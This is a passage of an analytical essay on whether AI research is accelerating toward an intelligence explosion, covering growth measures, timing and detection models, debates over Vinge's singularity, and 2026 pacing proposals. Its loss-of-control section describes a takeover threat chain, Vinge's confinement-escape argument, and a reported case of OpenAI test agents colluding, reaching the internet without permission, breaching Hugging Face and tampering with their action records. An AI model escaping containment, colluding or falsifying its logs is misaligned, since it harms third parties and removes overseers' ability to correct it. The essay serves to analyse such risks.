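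METR's baseline for Anthropic starts in March 2024, so it falls almost entirely within this faster period. If the two increases multiplied, progress would now be about 3.6 times as fast as in 2022 and 2023. The two increases seem to have had different causes, although the speeds alone might look like a growth rate that keeps rising.

In a separate analysis, Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted data left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures had accelerated. Two straight trends described the data best, with a jump between them and the second two to three times as steep as the first. Epoch AI also tried hyperbolas, so this result is some evidence against a continuously rising growth rate over that period.

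The index has risen unusually fast since then. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, 20 points above the 154 for Gemini 3 Pro, which was released a year earlier. The trend since September 2024 has been about 14 points a year. The comparison is rough, because the confidence interval for the Gemini score alone runs from about 151.5 to 158.4.

The forum post *METR Time Horizons* reported that the time horizons of recent models doubled about every 3.5 months, down from every seven. At that rate, the horizon grows more than tenfold in a year, compared with about 3.3-fold before. The post also considered a return to seven-month doublings by the end of 2026. Models soon became too capable for the test. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quoted METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of "at least" 16 hours. Kinniment and colleagues concluded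 in November that the abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure, even with longer tasks.

Companies also measure pretraining loss, which does not run out of difficult questions so quickly. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict text, and its loss is lower when it gives the actual next piece of text a higher probability. OpenAI published this loss, as log-perplexity, for 13 models, measured on parts of its own codebase that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast.

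Loss can fall because a company uses more computing as well as because it has better methods, so the change doesn't mean that OpenAI's research became seven times as productive. The fit also consists of two straight lines, so it describes only one change of speed. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) released Anthropic's loss curve in reply to OpenAI's proposal to use loss in setting limits on development. He pointed out that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve science problems.

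Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also wrote that better algorithms had contributed more than computing to recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, fewer than outsiders usually estimated. This makes a software-driven explosion more plausible, because software was already the main source of progress. But Kaplan called computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so the better algorithms may have depended on a growing supply of chips for experiments.

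Gundlach and colleagues found that many algorithms save more computing on larger training runs, but this may matter less for companies' own measurements of progress. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argued that a company that measures its progress every few months compares runs of similar size, so growth in computing hardly inflates the result. He guessed that companies do measure it this way and asked them to publish the data that would settle the matter.

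### The threshold for self-sustaining acceleration

Chan and colleagues, citing the July 2026 paper by Cunningham and colleagues, judged that the productivity gains from automation had not yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems were probably approaching it. Crossing this threshold requires AI's contribution to keep growing, because ideas get harder to find and progress would otherwise slow again, even after a large speed-up.

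In the research equation with labour alone, each doubling of software efficiency must multiply effective labour by more than 2^(1/r). That is a rise of more than 64 per cent if r is 1.4, as before, and more than 91 per cent if r is 1.07, Tadepalli's figure.

The staff reports allow a rough comparison with these figures. Staff reported a fourfold speed-up in April and a twelvefold one in the autumn, so reported labour tripled in about six months. If software efficiency doubled every 4.5 months, it doubled 1.3 times in that period, and labour rose by about 128 per cent per doubling. If efficiency improved twice as fast, labour rose by only 51 per cent per doubling. The first result is above both thresholds and the second is below both. The comparison still works if staff always exaggerate by the same factor, but not if they exaggerate more as the models improve.

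A limited supply of chips raises the threshold. If labour has only half the weight in research, as in Cotra's calculation, and the computing available for experiments stays fixed, labour must rise by 169 per cent with each doubling of efficiency, even with an r of 1.4. Neither result is that high. On these numbers, Anthropic's faster progress is not yet a software-driven explosion, although growth in computing and staff could sustain the faster pace. Cotra warns that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, but this applies only if the acceleration compounds, which the published data do not establish.

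### Why an explosion would not have an exact date

Even if the threshold were crossed and every parameter known, nobody could calculate the date exactly. Li and colleagues started from Chan and colleagues' equation but replaced smooth progress with separate improvements that arrive at random times. Each improvement multiplies software quality by the same factor, and better software tends to make the next one arrive sooner. They kept the growth exponent of 1.39 and a starting pace equivalent to one doubling every 4.5 months.

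In this model, randomness does not affect whether there is a blow-up, which still depends on whether r is above 1, but it turns the date into a probability distribution. Its width depends on the size of the improvements:

| Size of each improvement | Average blow-up date (months) | Range containing 90% of dates (months) | Chance of blow-up within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 | 15.5–17.9 | almost zero |
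| 10% | 17.0 | 13.4–21.0 | 0.7% |
| Doubling | 19.0 | 9.7–31.9 | 14% |
| Tenfold | 25.2 | 6.9–57.0 | 20% |

Long and short waits largely cancel out when there are many small improvements, but when there are only a few large ones, an unusually long wait for the first can delay everything after it. Nobody knows which row is closest to real AI research, because an "improvement" could be a breakthrough such as the transformer or a minor change to training code.

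As the blow-up approaches, the uncertainty about its date shrinks only in proportion to the time left. For doublings, the expected time left is always about 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, and 90 per cent of outcomes lie between 2.1 and 7.1 times. When a doubling takes a month, the blow-up is therefore likely to be between two and seven months away. A response that takes a year would have to begin while a doubling still took at least 5.6 months to have a 95 per cent chance of finishing in time. The model starts at 4.5 months, so even a response begun at the start would be too late to have that chance.

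Uncertainty about r matters even more. Li and colleagues fitted a distribution to a published 90 per cent interval for r, from 0.73 to 2.09, and found a 74 per cent probability that r was above 1. In those cases, the median time to the blow-up was 17.3 months if progress was smooth, with a 15 per cent chance of more than five years and a 7 per cent chance of more than ten. The average time was infinite, because values of r just above 1 give extremely long waits.

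### How many improvements it takes to detect an explosion

Li and colleagues also calculated how soon an ideal observer could distinguish an explosion from steady exponential growth. The observer sees exactly when each improvement arrives and knows the starting rate. Either improvements keep arriving at that rate, or each one raises the rate by a known percentage. The observer has to choose between these two possibilities after a number of improvements fixed in advance.

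The early waits reveal very little, because random variation hides a small change in the rate. Let ℓ be the amount by which each improvement raises the natural logarithm of the arrival rate. After k improvements the logarithm has risen by kℓ, and the evidence from the next wait is roughly proportional to (kℓ)². Adding this up over n improvements gives about ℓ²n³/3. To keep the chance of either error at a chosen level, the total has to reach 4z², where z comes from the normal distribution and is 1.645 for a 5 per cent error. Solving for n gives

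n ≈ (12z²)^(1/3) × ℓ^(−2/3)

If each improvement makes the software 5 per cent better and the growth exponent is again 0.39 above 1, then ℓ is 0.39 times the natural logarithm of 1.05, or 0.0190. Each improvement therefore raises the arrival rate by about 1.9 per cent. The first factor in the formula is 3.19 and the second is about 14.0, so n is about 45.

By then the software is about nine times as good as at the start, and improvements are arriving 2.4 times as fast. At the starting pace Li and colleagues used, reaching this point takes nearly ten months on average, which leaves about seven months before the blow-up. If each improvement is only 1 per cent, the observer needs 130 of them but can decide after 6.6 months, with about ten months left. If each improvement is a doubling, the observer needs only nine, but they take 17.3 months and leave less than two. Progress is by then more than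 ten times as fast as at the start.

Real observers may not know the starting rate. Li and colleagues expect an observer who does not to need about 1.59 times as many improvements, or roughly 71 in the 5 per cent case, but they have not proved this. Observers also do not know when an acceleration might begin, which makes it harder to detect, and checking again after every improvement increases the risk of a false alarm.

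It is also unclear what to count. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model, grouped into 372 families of related results, and withdrew three of them a day later because of a sign error. In AI research, outsiders mostly see finished models, each combining many improvements made at unknown times.

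## The singularity as a social claim: prediction, adaptation and control

If outsiders cannot recognise an explosion until it is well under way, they may have little time to respond. This worry belongs to the social sense of "singularity", which combines claims about prediction, adaptation and control. The prediction claim is that people cannot foresee a world run by minds greater than their own. The adaptation claim is that change comes faster than governments, companies and professions can respond. The control claim is that people can no longer correct or stop the process.

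Any of these can be true without the others. A casino cannot predict the next roulette number but can close the table at any time. An aeroplane passenger knows where the plane will land but cannot steer it.

### Prediction

In 1993 Vinge wrote that science fiction writers had been among the first to feel "an opaque wall across the future". Writers who had once set their wildest stories millions of years ahead now found that their most careful extrapolations led to something unknowable much sooner. He drew an analogy with evolution, in which animals mostly adapt at the pace of natural selection, while people can solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying out possibilities in their heads. He expected superhuman minds to differ from us as radically as we differ from other animals, so that "our models must be discarded".

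In September 1998 the economist Robin Hanson collected replies to Vinge in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. The physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out that a prediction does not have to be certain. Before the 1996 American election, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but there were good reasons to think it very likely. Nielsen would call the future unpredictable only if we had to give every possibility the same probability. Physics already excludes some possibilities. No machine, however intelligent, is likely to send signals faster than light. In 1982, using only facts known since the 1920s, physicists proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. People can therefore discover limits on machines they do not know how to build.

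Nick Bostrom argued that a powerful system's behaviour follows from what it values. If its designers choose those values and make no serious mistake, they can predict roughly what kind of world it will bring about, though perhaps not what it would be like to live there. He also saw a practical problem with Vinge's claim. If people could know nothing about the world after a singularity, they would have no reason to aim for a good one, because they could not tell which present actions would help.

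Vinge had compared people facing superhuman minds to goldfish facing people. Hanson answered that goldfish fail to understand us because they cannot think abstractly, whereas people can, and have sciences of mind and computation that apply to many possible minds. He expected the future to become gradually harder to foresee, as it usually does, instead of becoming unforeseeable beyond a certain point. In the email discussion that followed, Hal Finney added that an insect can predict people well enough for its own purposes. For example, a butterfly that avoids all large animals will avoid most collectors without knowing what a collector is.

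Vinge claimed less in his answer than in his essay. He said only that progress driven by superhuman minds would be harder to understand than past advances, in kind as well as degree, and admitted that he enjoyed speculating about it. This weaker claim is convincing. A weaker chess player cannot predict every move of a stronger one, because anyone who could would play just as well. But the weaker player can predict that the stronger one will win, because both know what the stronger one is trying to do. Similarly, forecasts about a world with superhuman AI depend heavily on knowing the systems' goals. If their developers do not know these goals, the most useful predictions are lost, and the limit on prediction becomes a much bigger problem.

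### Adaptation

Whether change is too fast depends on how quickly people can respond as well as on how quickly AI improves. In Ord's example, a constant tenfold speed-up brings a decade of progress every year, which could be overwhelming without any singularity. Suppose that capability doubles every year when people do all the research, and that a new law takes two years to write, debate and pass. At the human pace, capability quadruples in that time. At twice that pace, which is METR's estimate for Anthropic, it rises 16-fold. At ten times the human pace, it doubles about every five weeks and rises about a millionfold before the law passes.

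Ord describes two further effects of speed. If a company releases a new model every six months, each release in this example contains five years of ordinary progress, so society would have few chances to learn from the milder harms of intermediate systems. A competitor three months behind the leader would lag by two and a half years of ordinary progress, which makes it more likely that one company or country gains a lasting advantage.

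Introducing AI laws in stages could take too long. Before his proposals of November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recommended starting with transparency laws, which would supply the evidence for stricter rules later. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* objected that this was too slow given his own estimate that powerful AI was only one or two years away. The objection is sound if the stricter rules must wait for years of evidence. A legislature could avoid that delay by passing both stages together and specifying in advance what evidence would bring the stricter rules into force.

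Some responses can speed up along with the danger. Chan and colleagues expect that in cybersecurity, which is mostly digital, attack and defence could both move at the speed of AI. Defence is harder in biology. AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine. The order of advances also matters, since a model that can help with biological weapons might arrive before good safeguards against misuse.

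The main argument against the adaptation claim is that AI will change society only as fast as people and organisations can put it to use. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI is transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. Narayanan and Kapoor had developed the idea in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), which treated AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet. Max More made a similar point in Hanson's 1998 collection, where he predicted a surge instead of a singularity. He wrote that even a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of slower people and companies. Businesses had used computers for decades before productivity visibly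 improved.

Many sceptics note only that slow clinical trials limit what faster drug design can achieve. Kapoor and colleagues also ask whether regulators could speed up trials, for example by replacing some with computer simulations. They doubt that AI research itself is close to running without people. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers by leading AI agents.

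This argument is strongest for effects that institutions must approve or carry out, such as new medicines or changes in how courts and schools work, and weaker for effects that need nobody's permission. A criminal who uses AI to break into a hospital's computers does not have to wait for the hospital to reorganise. AI companies can also adopt their own systems much faster than a hospital can, so their research could accelerate while most of the economy changed slowly. People might then have longer to adapt to AI at work than to attacks that use AI.

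In 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Within hours the company had disabled both models for every customer. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* presents the episode as evidence that AI capability is advancing faster than the institutions that govern it. The episode is also evidence that a government could still get a leading company to switch off its best products in less than a day. But the government apparently lacked a way to restrict some users without cutting off everyone.

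### From fast progress to lost control

Speed alone does not put a process beyond human control. In a nuclear reactor's chain reaction, most neutrons cause the next round of fissions within about a ten-thousandth of a second. If each round were 0.1 per cent larger than the last and all the neutrons were this fast, the reactor's power would rise about 22,000-fold in one second. But just under 1 per cent of the neutrons emerge seconds later, and engineers run the reactor so that the reaction cannot grow without them. The average generation time is then nearly a tenth of a second, and the same 0.1 per cent growth raises power by only one or two per cent a second, which leaves plenty of time to move the control rods.

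Control can also fail when change is slow. Carbon dioxide emissions have risen for more than two centuries, and governments have had decades to act, but each has an incentive to let others pay for the cuts.

An argument from fast AI progress to lost control therefore needs several more premises. In full, it runs roughly as follows:

1. AI research speeds up until people can no longer check most of it themselves.
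2. The AI systems that take over the checking do not do it reliably.
3. Some AI systems have aims that differ from those of the people responsible for them.
4. These systems can prevent people from correcting them, for example by hiding faults in their successors or by running copies of themselves elsewhere.
5. Nobody is able and willing to pause the research in time.

People could keep control however fast progress was if reliable systems did the checking, or if somebody could and would stop the research. Faster progress makes several of the premises more likely, because it leaves less time to check and to agree on a pause, but it does not make any of them certain.

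Some evidence points to weaker oversight. Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less of the research, they will lose the opportunity to find problems and the expertise to recognise them. Nobody has yet found a reliable way to use AI systems to oversee other AI systems, and the latest generations are harder to oversee. Ord adds that a single AI system with the wrong aims could deliberately corrupt all its successors if it helps to build them.

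In 2026, OpenAI gave about 1,200 of its internal agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. This is strong evidence that current systems can break out of a test environment and try to hide it. It is weaker evidence that the agents had lasting aims of their own, since they were working on tests OpenAI had set. People also found out what the agents had done and investigated. A more capable system might continue to operate outside its developer's computers, where nobody could easily switch it off.

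Vinge had argued in 1993 that confinement could not work. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed keeping superhuman machines behind physical barriers or strict rules, so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would have about 19,000 years to think for every week of the masters' time, and would surely come up with "helpful advice" that led to freedom. He also thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able, so competition would favour the more dangerous versions.

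The prisoner in this story already wants to get out, so the argument assumes that the machine's aims differ from its owners'. It also assumes that the owners keep taking the machine's advice. But the story shows how speed makes the other problems worse, because the slower side has to get its barriers right in advance. Vinge's point about rules depends on competition, so it would be weaker if a law bound all the competitors.

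People could also lose control to other people. Chan and colleagues observe that the checks between states, companies and branches of government work only while nobody can vastly outthink and outperform everyone else. A state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one. A few officials or executives with secret access to the best systems might use them to manipulate important decision-makers. In the longer run, a leader who had automated the main work of government would need fewer people's cooperation to seize power.

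This route does not require AI systems with aims of their own, and perfectly obedient systems would make it easier. Preventing it is therefore a separate task from making AI do what its developers intend. Chan and colleagues also give reasons it might not happen. AI could become superhuman in narrow fields long before it becomes superhuman in general, which would give society more time, and rivals could obtain similar systems before the leader gained a decisive advantage.

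### Slowing the loop

Several 2026 proposals address the last premise by giving people a way to slow the research. The best known is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter that employees of the leading AI companies published in July. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta among their employers, and the number of signers later reached 1,171. The signers wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to "deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop such tools. They wanted the option of slowing down but did not ask anyone to use it yet, so the title of ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) overstated their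 request.

Amodei made more specific proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The leading companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training. A company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

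In Ord's terms, the wait would lengthen the generation time and set a minimum for it, much as the late neutrons do in a reactor. A 60-day wait would allow at most six rounds a year, and a 90-day wait at most four. If each model were twice as good at AI research as the last, ability could rise at most 64-fold a year with the 60-day wait and 16-fold with the 90-day wait, even if everything else took no time. Like any minimum round length, the wait would rule out a singularity but not very fast growth.

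A fixed wait also has more effect as the loop gets faster. A 90-day wait doubles the length of a 90-day round but makes a nine-day round 11 times as long. The rule would therefore slow a company much more during an explosion, when people would need the time most, than at today's pace.

However, the wait applies only to much stronger models. A company might avoid it by making a series of small improvements, or by rewriting the scaffold around a model it already uses. Ord mentions a different limit, on how much capabilities may rise in a given period, as do Chan and colleagues. This would restrict the size of the gains as well as their number. But regulators would need a trustworthy measure of capability, and METR has found that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

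Chan and colleagues also suggest preparing ways to pause particular research workloads in data centres, which would stop the loop while the pause lasted. They would require companies to report how much of their research is done by AI and how fast it is progressing. A government would need these reports to know when to use its other powers, though reporting alone would not slow the loop.

A rule in one country could let another take the lead. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that openly available models trail the best closed ones by four months. If the leading companies waited 60 days in each of two rounds and their rivals did not, they would lose that lead. Vinge thought that progress would continue even if every government feared the result, because the advantages of automation are so great that a ban only ensures that somebody else gets them first. This objection is strong against one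 country acting alone but much weaker against an agreement whose parties can check each other's compliance, which is why the letter's signers asked for an international effort and why Chan and colleagues want research on verification.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The danger is real but varies by measure. A small company would find it harder than Anthropic to pay for risk assessments and resident evaluators, unless the rules covered only the most advanced developers. A wait before using a much stronger model would mainly hold back the leaders and help their rivals catch up. The power to block training is the easiest to abuse, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a government could use badly designed rules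 to slow every company except a favourite. Sacks's objection is a reason to write the rules carefully, but it does not show that the leading companies can safely do without them.

Kapoor and colleagues think slower change is useful for gaining time, but they criticise people who make slowing AI the main defence. They expect highly capable models to stay widely available whatever the leading companies do, so they would put more effort into resilience, which they consider the most neglected part of managing AI risks. Examples include hospitals that can withstand a cyberattack and laboratories that can detect a new virus early. The two approaches are compatible, since resilience takes years to build and a slower loop would provide some of that time.

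### The singularity as a belief

Some people have organised their lives around the singularity. The writer Mark Plus coined the word "Singularitarian" in 1991 for someone who believes in the singularity, and it later came to mean someone who works to bring one about. Yudkowsky's *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000) described the singularity as a secular event that was possible, beneficial and worth working towards. That year he co-founded the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Within eight months he began to worry that a very intelligent machine would not automatically be benevolent, and he turned from building powerful AI to making it safe.

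Critics have long compared belief in the singularity to religious prophecy. In 2008 the science journalist John Horgan called the singularity a religious vision and quoted the novelist Ken MacLeod's phrase "the rapture for nerds". The two are similar in that many believers in the singularity expect a sudden transformation within their own lifetimes, after which they may live for ever. In Hanson's collection, Sandberg worried that people who say nobody can predict anything after the singularity end the discussion, just as religious believers do when they say that something is the will of God.

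The usual reply is that a belief's origins do not settle whether it is true. Johannes Kepler looked for order in the planets' movements partly for religious reasons, and astronomers still use his laws. Similarly, people's hope of living for ever makes the arguments about research returns and bottlenecks neither better nor worse.

But the comparison does affect how much other people's confidence should count as evidence. If many people want the singularity to happen, the number who expect it is weak evidence that it will. Pedersen's joke date, for example, measured excitement about AI more than what AI could do. Good's missed dates are another reason to be cautious about confident predictions.

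In 1993, Vinge made his prophecy of a singularity more like a scientific prediction by saying what would count against it. If no singularity was coming, he wrote, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because nobody would be able to automate the increasingly complicated design work. There would be very powerful computers, but nothing would ever "wake up". Five years later, he ranked a world without a singularity second among several possible futures, because people might never learn to manage the complexity of software. Computing has kept improving since then, and AI now helps to design chips, so the sign he described did not appear. This does not confirm his prediction, because hardware and software can improve for decades without any runaway.

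Expecting a singularity can change what people do, whether or not one is possible. A government that believes its rival is about to gain a decisive lead may threaten or attack it first, as Chan and colleagues fear. A company that believes somebody is bound to build superintelligence has a reason to build it first. Vinge's claim that the singularity will happen if it can may discourage the agreements that could prove him wrong. The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* hoped their letter would have the opposite effect. One of them, John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said it would help make it common knowledge that AI developers might need to coordinate.
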